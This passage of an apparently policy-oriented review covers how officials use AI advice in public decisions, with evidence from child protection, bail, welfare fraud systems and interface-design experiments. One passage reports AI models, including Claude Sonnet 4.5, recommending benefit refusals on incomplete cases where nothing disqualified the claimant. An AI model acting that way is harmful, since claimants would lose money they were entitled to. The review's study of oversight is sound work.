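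The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot with 1,000 staff over the same three months. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), most users saved some time, mainly on written work, but scheduling and making images took longer with the tool. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) adds a comparison group. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the department gave Copilot licences to 3,549 staff. It surveyed them and a sample of colleagues without Copilot, then adjusted for differences in jobs, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction and the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

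This is better evidence than a survey of users alone, but every outcome was still self-reported. Staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work before the trial. Many also had a motive to answer favourably, since 77% were "extremely interested" in keeping their licences when the trial ended. The department gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the results are about office work at headquarters rather than casework.

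The Colorado trial is a reason to be cautious about self-reported time savings. Half of its adjudicators believed the tool saved time, but the timings showed practically no difference. People may remember how quickly a draft appeared and forget how long they spent correcting it.

Real savings in time can also be hard to see in an office's results. If a letter-writing assistant saves the housing officer 20 minutes a day, that is 4% of her seven-and-a-half-hour day, or enough for one more claim. If she still decides 30 claims, the council's figures will not change. She may have used the time to phone a claimant about an unexplained deposit. That would be a benefit, but the council would find it only by checking whether her decisions had become more accurate.

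Governments have adopted AI assistants without waiting for measured results. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rollout that followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day, more than twice the Department for Work and Pensions' estimate.

Later in 2026, Japan's Digital Agency surveyed government employees about Gennai, its generative AI system for officials. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports an estimated time saving of 1.83 hours a week. That is about 22 minutes a day, close to the British figures. But 31% of respondents rarely or never used the system.

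Evaluations can also be published too late to guide a decision. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. Redbox was an assistant the department had developed for its own staff, who could ask it questions and upload documents. By February the department had already renamed it and changed its purpose, according to the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). The new version focuses on specific, repeated tasks, such as checking the quality of submissions to ministers, instead of general conversation. These tasks are easier to evaluate, because reviewers can compare submissions written with and without the tool, not knowing which is which.

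## What do officers do with AI advice in deployed systems?

Officers accept most AI advice in deployed systems, but the share they reject varies widely. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of a computer's classifications, while child-protection workers in the Pittsburgh area rejected about a third of a tool's strongest recommendations. Often only these override rates are available, and it is hard to tell from them whether an officer's review does any good. The evidence is better in child protection and the courts, where researchers could compare decisions with later events or with the decisions of people who had no advice.

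### Three override rates

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered the answers from an interview, the program calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100, a figure that covers at most the system's first year and a half. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile.

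Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool's result in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the risk level VioGén assigned about 95% of the time.

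These rates measure different things. Police officers could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so the other 5% were all increases, and we can't tell how often officers thought a rating was too high. Polish clerks could influence a profile by choosing a different answer to a vague interview question, which the statistics would count as agreement rather than an override.

### What a rate can show

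The override rate alone doesn't show whether officers changed the right recommendations, as with the two housing officers who each overrode 10%. A rate of 3% is ideal if officers catch exactly the 3% of advice that is wrong, but harmful if they override only good advice. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking the advice.

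If officers change few recommendations, they can correct few errors. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and officers change 3% of its recommendations, at least 7% of the decisions will be wrong, even if every change corrects an error. This reasoning is harder to apply to a risk score, because a tool that puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 20% has not made an error if he does not reoffend.

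A council could learn more from its override rate by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of old claims again, without telling them what the system or the officer decided. Suppose officers overrode 300 of 10,000 recommendations, and the experienced staff agree with the officer in 60 of 100 sampled overrides and find that 10 of 500 sampled acceptances were wrong. Applied to all the claims, these results suggest that the officers corrected about 180 errors, introduced 120 and missed 194. Their review therefore prevented about 60 wrong decisions overall, but caught slightly less than half of the system's errors.

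### When the tool showed the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will enter foster care, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but workers can still close the case if a supervisor approves.

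For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to read some of the county's data as zeros. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some families wrongly received the "mandatory" label and others that should have received it did not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to study whether workers could recognise bad advice, because it would have been unethical to create such errors deliberately in cases involving real children.

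Workers investigated 66% of all the cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those wrongly given that label because of the fault. They were somewhat better than chance at picking out the wrong labels, but still followed most of them.

The hotline workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators who visited the families agreed to provide services more often in the underestimated cases, which suggests that the hotline workers recognised real problems.

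"Wrong" here means that the score differed from the one the tool should have shown, regardless of whether the family was safe or dangerous. Some families with a mistaken label may have needed a visit because of what the caller said, so following the label was not always an error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they heard the allegations themselves and could still look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Later recruits may lack this advantage, in which case Bainbridge's warning about industrial operators who never practise manual control would apply to them too.

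The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the population is Black. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined how racial differences changed after the county introduced the tool. Before then, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and six points more likely when the children had the same risk score.

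The overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both gaps narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default.

Some other change in 2016 could have affected Black and white families differently. To check this for removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared the reports with another group that state law required the county to investigate regardless of their score, and got similar results. Two of the three researchers lead a research programme on such tools, so independent confirmation would be especially useful.

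Cheng and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. The two findings are compatible, because workers with the tool may treat families more equally than either workers without it or the tool alone. But the tool-only result is hypothetical, because the county never intended to let the tool decide.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that risk scores need not increase interventions in minority families. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting these tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%, with the reductions concentrated among Hispanic and Black children and children at relatively low risk.

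### Fewer injuries without following the score

Child-protection agencies can also measure whether advice helps children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the teams could see a score predicting the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, but they were free to ignore it.

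Researchers followed the trial's 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the other group. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 (p = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower in the group with scores, and the evidence for that difference was slightly stronger (p = 0.046).

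The teams did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. An auditor who checked only how closely decisions matched the scores might have concluded that the teams had ignored the tool.

Grimon and Mills offer an explanation based on the teams' notes. The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection, which workers would otherwise have had to look up. With the score available, their discussions seem to have focused more on the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. The gains were greatest in complex cases. A high score may also have been a poor reason to investigate a family again if an investigator had visited a few months earlier.

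In 11% of the cases where workers should have had the score, a software fault made it temporarily unavailable. The children's outcomes in those cases resembled those in the group without scores, which is some evidence that the score had a real effect. But the trial found no significant change in new reports of maltreatment or removals from home. It also found that workers with the score investigated low-risk Black children much less often, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

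Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. If that is right, real public decisions showed complementarity, which laboratory experiments rarely find. But the estimate comes from simulations, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide.

In another trial, decisions did move towards the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk, but their decisions about other children changed little. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no sign that the score had widened racial gaps.

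### Inside the meetings

Researchers can usually see only the advice and the decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, obtained transcripts of what caseworkers said while deciding. The transcripts come from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, and cover 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some of these reports to teams with access to a risk score.

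The caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegations, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score, which again ran from 1 to 20.

The caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how many children with each score later entered foster care, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

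The caseworkers took the score as confirmation when it agreed with their decision and looked for faults in the tool when it disagreed. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team. This pattern resembles the selective adherence of the Dutch police officers in the experiment with fleeing suspects.

Some of their objections were sound. The tool did not use the new allegations, so its scores could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child or that the parents were divorcing. In other objections, caseworkers speculated that alcohol problems had inflated a score, or expected parents' criminal records to raise it, although the tool did not use those records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

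A score changed the decision in only two cases. In both, the team had planned not to investigate but decided to act after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and the decision.

This result does not prove that the Douglas County tool was useless, because the Colorado trial that found fewer hospital admissions also found almost no relationship between scores and decisions. In that trial, the team saw the score after hearing the allegations and before its main discussion, so the score could influence the discussion, whereas the team in Douglas County usually saw it after making up their minds. That may explain why it had so little effect, though the transcripts also come from the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

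Interviews in other agencies suggest that outright deference is uncommon. Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, asked frontline staff how they used algorithmic tools. Most commonly, they combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. How well they understood the tool and whether they could suggest changes to it seemed to influence their approach. However, people don't always describe their own habits accurately, as the airline pilots with the false fire alert showed.

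### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Imai and colleagues (2023) tested one, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the score and a recommendation in some cases but not others.

The score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. It appeared to lead to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for some men rated as risky. A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions, partly by imposing cash bail too often. The trial had only one judge, who may have been better at these decisions or more stubborn than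 most judges.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared many judges in a system that assigned cases more or less at random. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and the other 10% did better, and that most judges chose their overrides no better than chance. An average override rate for the court would not show these differences between judges, and a rule that gave every judge the same freedom to depart from the advice would not account for them.

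Officers can also treat groups unequally when they override advice. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky after the state introduced risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew because judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely, and because judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black.

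This is stronger evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch experiments with fictional teachers, because the judges made real decisions. It does not establish why they followed the scores selectively. A judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out, and such facts may be more common in one group than another.

### What the Dutch reviewers saw

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay benefits, often in amounts large enough to ruin them. From 2013, the authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials reviewed by hand. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

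Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score. An official therefore knew that the system had flagged a family as suspicious, but not whether the cause was a doubtful invoice or a foreign passport. She could ask the parents for documents and check these for problems, but she could not assess the reason for the flag and reject it if it was unsound.

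The review could also make the model look better than it was. Suppose 10% of applications from Dutch and foreign parents alike contain a paperwork mistake. If officials check 500 applications from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. Anyone who ignores how many applications officials checked from each group will conclude that foreign parents make far more mistakes.

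The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to none of the benefit. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could therefore lead to a demand to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, so an official who thought it unjust had little room to decide otherwise.

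The risk model was only one of the ways families were caught up in the scandal. The authority also investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. Neither removing the model nor assigning a more attentive reviewer who had to apply the same repayment rule would have helped those parents.

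Dutch public bodies now publish registers of their algorithms, but a register can leave out the conditions under which officers work. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the register entry for a city's welfare tool, which applies the written rules and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. In workshops, eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices identified hazards they could not have found from the register alone, including that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision.

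### Michigan and Australia

In Michigan and Australia, officials mostly took no part in the decisions that harmed people. In October 2013, Michigan introduced a computer system, MiDAS, to find fraud in unemployment claims. It compared what workers and employers had reported, and sent the worker a questionnaire if the records did not match. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If they did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the money they had received.

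The state later reviewed nearly two years of these fraud findings and announced the results in 2017. Of about 40,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had been involved to some extent in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may have handled easier or clearer cases, but it was still far too high for a process with people in it.

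Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a faulty calculation. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and produce a debt that did not exist.

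Government staff had previously checked such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

More human review would have helped only if the reviewers could check debts without using the faulty method. An officer would have found the mistake at once by phoning an employer, but would have approved nearly every debt after checking only whether the software had divided the annual income correctly.

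### The Universal Credit test

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that helps select claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

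The selected claims go into the Targeted Case Review, which checks whether people are receiving the correct amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that selection can mean a claimant is receiving too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. A review can be stressful even if it finds nothing wrong, since claimants must supply evidence and the department can suspend their payments if they do not.

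The department has given Parliament a narrower assurance. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The department replied on 22 October that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of the figures and did not mention the test.

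The reply and the test are consistent, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff is involved between the two. But the distinction matters less to a claimant the model has selected. The reply also lists expanding these reviews among the measures meant to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31, so the department has a strong financial reason to look for overpayments.

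Benefits advisers had already struggled to find out how automation influences the reviews. A thread on one of their forums is titled *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, the only words the department had left visible in one part of a data protection assessment. The department had blacked out the same part of another assessment completely.

An override rate would be especially hard to interpret here, because the reviewer checks whether a claim is correct rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation to stop a payment. She also never sees the claims that the model passed over. To learn whether the model helps, the department would also have to review some claims at random. If it found errors in 300 of 1,000 selected claims and 280 of 1,000 random ones, the model would be adding very little. The department would also need to compare how often it reviews correct claims from different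 groups of people.

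## Which designs help officers catch bad advice?

Officers are most likely to catch bad advice if they see evidence they can check and form their own view before they see a recommendation. Explanations of the AI's reasoning help less, because they tend to make people agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. Most of the measures that work use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and researchers have tested few of them on public officials.

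### Explanations

An explanation gives the reasons for a recommendation, such as "refuse, because £200 arrives each month and the form lists only a pension". In theory, an officer can reject advice that comes with poor reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could correct the other. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

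People working with the AI did better than either alone, but showing them explanations brought no significant gain over showing them the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Earlier studies had looked more favourable because they compared people who had explanations with people working alone, rather than with the AI alone.

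The pilot for this experiment suggests that a reader who sees a cheerful first sentence highlighted may stop there and miss the complaint at the end of the review. Highlighting the words that supported each possible answer weakened this effect but did not make people more accurate overall. The housing officer's screen has one-sided highlighting, with two lines from a bank statement and nothing from the form.

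Language models can now write fluent explanations for any recommendation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had people predict a person's income, or whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from a simple prediction model. For each fact about the person, GPT-4 wrote a short passage on how it might have led to the advice. These passages did not significantly improve decisions, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to justify whatever the prediction model recommended, so wrong advice came with a justification too.

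They then trained a program on records of how people had reacted to the passages, and used it to choose which ones to show. In a second experiment, people who saw this smaller selection made more accurate decisions and followed less wrong advice. A council could copy the method only if it knew the right decision in many past claims. The council would also have a tool that chooses what officers read by predicting how the text will sway them, and a manager could use it to increase agreement with the AI instead of accuracy.

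### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, whose participants checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, also tested which parts of an AI checker's output were useful. They showed different parts to separate groups of about 72 people and compared these groups with one that had no help. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was lowest.

One group saw the checker's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict. This evidence helped where the checker was right, with 79.3% of the group's ratings correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Where the checker was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be chance.

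Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference, so the useful part was probably the selection of relevant quotations. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

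The checker may sometimes have found sound evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which would make showing evidence look safer than it is. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task through practice, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than having no help. An experienced housing officer might likewise gain little from seeing the evidence and do worse with a recommendation.

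An evidence display for the housing officer would show the deposits, the rule on income and the claimant's own words, each with a link to the source page. As with the court assistant in Los Angeles, the officer could not tell from these links what the software had missed. The council could reduce that risk by showing everything the claimant wrote in free text, instead of only the passages the system selected.

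### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is meant to help officers judge when to be careful. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a verdict with a confidence figure relied too much on the verdict for sentences where it was wrong, even though the figures were fairly accurate and were low for those sentences. People who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly worse than the unaided group. Showing a confidence figure may therefore add to a recommendation's authority even when the figure is low.

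The confidence figure can still help the council divide officers' time between claims, but only if it is accurate, and its accuracy varies by task. When Xu and colleagues asked a language model to detect deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The council can check its system's confidence figures against past claims. Of 100 claims with a confidence of about 87%, about 87 recommendations should have been right. If only 70 were, the figure is too high. The council should run this check separately for refusals and for claims with written notes, because a figure that is right on average can be far too high for one group.

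### Two answers or smaller questions

A system can also give its two most likely answers, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment this reliably helped people only when the model was right. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. A screen that listed "refuse" first and "ask the claimant" second might work much like one that showed only "refuse".

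The researchers compared this with delegating parts of the problem. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them, people handled those where its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined the results. This time there was no sign that people did better only where the model was right. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required a web search.

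Delegation failed on other tasks. Accuracy at detecting deception did not improve, and accuracy on advanced science questions fell by about 42 points. In the deception tasks, the model split a conversation into questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The comparison used only 122 questions from several sources, so the figures for single tasks are rough. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of whether participants saw the model's proposed answers, which makes the result hard to interpret.

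Delegation would have prevented the refusal of the retired driver's claim if one of the smaller questions had been "Why does he receive this money?" If the questions had covered only whether the deposits were regular and whether they appeared on the form, the officer would have confirmed both facts and refused the claim.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Evidence doesn't help an officer who clicks "accept" before reading it. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. For example, doctors may use a checklist or take a short time-out before settling on a diagnosis.

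In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

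The forced pauses significantly reduced overreliance, although people still followed some wrong suggestions they would have avoided on their own. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The pauses were also more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort, so a council could not count on them to improve the work of officers who do not.

A 30-second wait on each of 30 claims adds up to 15 minutes a day, the time one claim takes. Deciding first takes much longer because the officer has to read the evidence herself, but it gives the council a record of her own view, which it needs to measure how far she relies on the system. The participants were also new to the task. After a few months, an officer who finds deciding first annoying may enter "pay" on every claim just to see the recommendation.

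### Asking what the AI has assumed

Designers can also use a forced pause to ask the reviewer a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

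Participants who named an assumption accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from participants who got no question, so the comparison does not show that either question helps. Participants rated the two questions together as most helpful, but the combination did not measurably improve their judgment, so officers' preferences are a poor guide to which designs work.

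A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. But the order of the four groups is exactly the reverse of that in the raw data, and the tasks that people had found harder appear easier. The adjusted analysis may have mistakenly calculated the odds of an inaccurate judgment. If so, the assumptions question did help, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

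In interviews with 12 other people, the questions often led them back to source documents they had barely looked at. The housing officer needs to do the same. If the screen asked her, "What does this refusal assume about the £200?", she would have to answer that it treats the money as income, and might then look for a reason to think it isn't.

### When the AI should hold back

Sometimes the right recommendation is to find out more before deciding. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Stanford University examined how often AI systems recognise this. With help from Colorado's labour department, the researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance. In 56% of them, they left out at least one fact needed for the decision.

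Researchers gave four AI systems the relevant law and the state's guidance for adjudicators. The systems were right on 84–90% of the complete cases but on an average of only 15% of the incomplete ones, where the correct answer was that the case could not be decided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended refusal in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant.

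Telling the systems to hold back when something was missing made them hold back too often on complete cases. GPT 5.2 improved from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. An office using it this way would ask many claimants unnecessary questions.

Afane and colleagues then made a language model work through an evidence checklist before it could reach a conclusion:

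1. The system copies the relevant passages from the law and the state's guidance, without drawing any conclusion.
2. It turns them into a list of requirements, factors to consider and principles from court decisions.
3. It compares each item with the facts of the case. If the facts satisfy an item, it quotes the passage that shows this. If they do not address it, it judges whether the gap could change the outcome. Conflicting accounts from the worker and the employer count as a gap.
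4. A separate step reviews this work and can overturn it.
5. If no important gap remains, the system recommends a decision. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that someone needs to find.

One case concerns a worker who quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the state's rules, it matters whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The case includes the local pay range, which helps with the first question, but no information about an objection. A checklist shows the officer that this information is missing.

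With the checklist, the system was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the separate review with the previous step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

The experiment tested the AI alone, without officers using it. The researchers created the gaps by deleting facts, whereas a real file may contain a vague letter or a bank statement that two people would read differently. Newer models may withhold a recommendation more often without a checklist. Even so, an officer has a much clearer task if the screen shows "find out why he receives £200" than if it shows "refuse" and she has to discover that something is missing.

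The checklist treats the stated facts of a case as true unless another fact contradicts them. If the council gave it the half-page summary, it might treat "undeclared income" as established, so it would need the original documents. If it still missed the note on page four, the claimant would be asked a question he had already answered, which is a nuisance but much better than a wrongful refusal.

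### Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes

Good interface design cannot make up for an impossible workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found this slow and frustrating and realised they could not finish in time.

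Afterwards they suggested better ways to use the time: checking answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and the work of students who might fail because of a small error. They also wanted to start where the AI was least confident, and to know what their role was. Some liked the idea of checking whatever was easiest or most fun, which would leave the hard cases to the AI.

An officer must decide every claim, but she can spend more time on some than on others. A claimant who is about to lose the money for rent is the equivalent of a failing student. The workshops produced ideas for designs that direct officers' time this way, but nobody measured whether these designs would catch more errors.

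For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the same research group followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on its behaviour. They found the work manageable but repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

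After two months, the researchers added several features to the tutors' screen. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also used the comments to change the assistant once, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers recorded the tutors' experience but did not count the errors they caught.

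The tutors also gave contradictory comments because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that a screen can display a standard only after someone has set one. The council likewise needs to set its standards before it asks officers to find errors. If one officer counts regular payments from a son as income and another does not, neither can say whether the system is wrong.

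### Seeded claims

Some airport X-ray machines add the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see weapons more often than they would in real bags alone, and the airport learns how many of the added weapons they miss.

A council could do the same with invented claims that come with wrong recommendations. Suppose an officer reviews 300 claims a week and the system is wrong on six. Adding six invented claims nearly doubles the share of errors she sees, from 2% to 4%. The extra claims take her 45 minutes a week, at seven and a half minutes each. After ten weeks she has reviewed 60 of them. If she has caught the error in 24, her catch rate is about 40%, give or take 12 percentage points.

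The council would also need seeded claims in which the recommendation looks suspicious but is right. Without them, it would not notice if the exercise made the officer reject more good advice. The council should vary the errors and include missing documents, or the officer will learn to look only for the kinds it plants. Because she cannot contact an invented claimant, the system has to accept "ask the claimant" as a correct response.

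Reading a claim takes far longer than looking at a picture of a bag, so the airport method may not work as well in an office. A council could find out by giving seeded claims to half its officers for a few months and comparing how many real errors the two groups miss.

### Second reviews, appeals and training

In a second review, another officer decides a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the review happens before the letters go out, it can prevent harm as well as measure it. Random samples are good at estimating the overall error rate but poor at finding rare faults. If the system loses a decisive note in one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 500 claims has about a 39% chance of including an affected claim. The council should also select some claims deliberately, such as refusals where the claimant wrote a long note.

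Appeals also provide feedback, but it arrives late and contains almost nothing about wrongful payments. It is more useful if the council sends each result, with the original recommendation, to the officer who made the decision, because otherwise only the appeals team learns from it.

Training should include the system's actual mistakes. Officers would especially need practice spotting missing evidence, because explaining the kinds of error to students in Skitka's experiment did not help them notice what the aid had left out. The council could give each officer 20 old claims, some with a vital page left out of the summary, and reveal the answer after each one. At 15 minutes a claim, this would take five hours. Doing some claims without AI would also help officers keep the skills they need to check its advice.

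These designs don't help if officers get into trouble for overriding the system. Some Polish job-centre clerks were afraid to change a computer's classification for that reason. The council can make accepting and overriding advice equally easy, for example by asking for a one-sentence reason whether an officer accepts or rejects a recommended refusal. It can also stop counting phone calls to claimants against an officer's daily target. Managers should not set a minimum or maximum override rate, because officers could meet it by overriding good advice or accepting bad advice.

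### The retired driver's claim again

In a redesigned review, the officer sees no recommendation when she opens the claim. The screen shows the six deposits of £200, the rule on income and everything the claimant wrote, including the note on page four. The checklist has one open item: "Reason for monthly payments not established." She reads the note, phones the claimant to confirm it, and records that the money is a loan repayment. The system shows its own result only after she has recorded hers. If the two still differ, a colleague reviews the claim before any letter goes out.

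The table gives an invented but plausible day for an officer who handles 30 claims.

| Work | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| 20 straightforward claims, at 8 minutes each | 160 |
| 10 claims with a missing fact or a possible refusal, at 25 minutes each | 250 |
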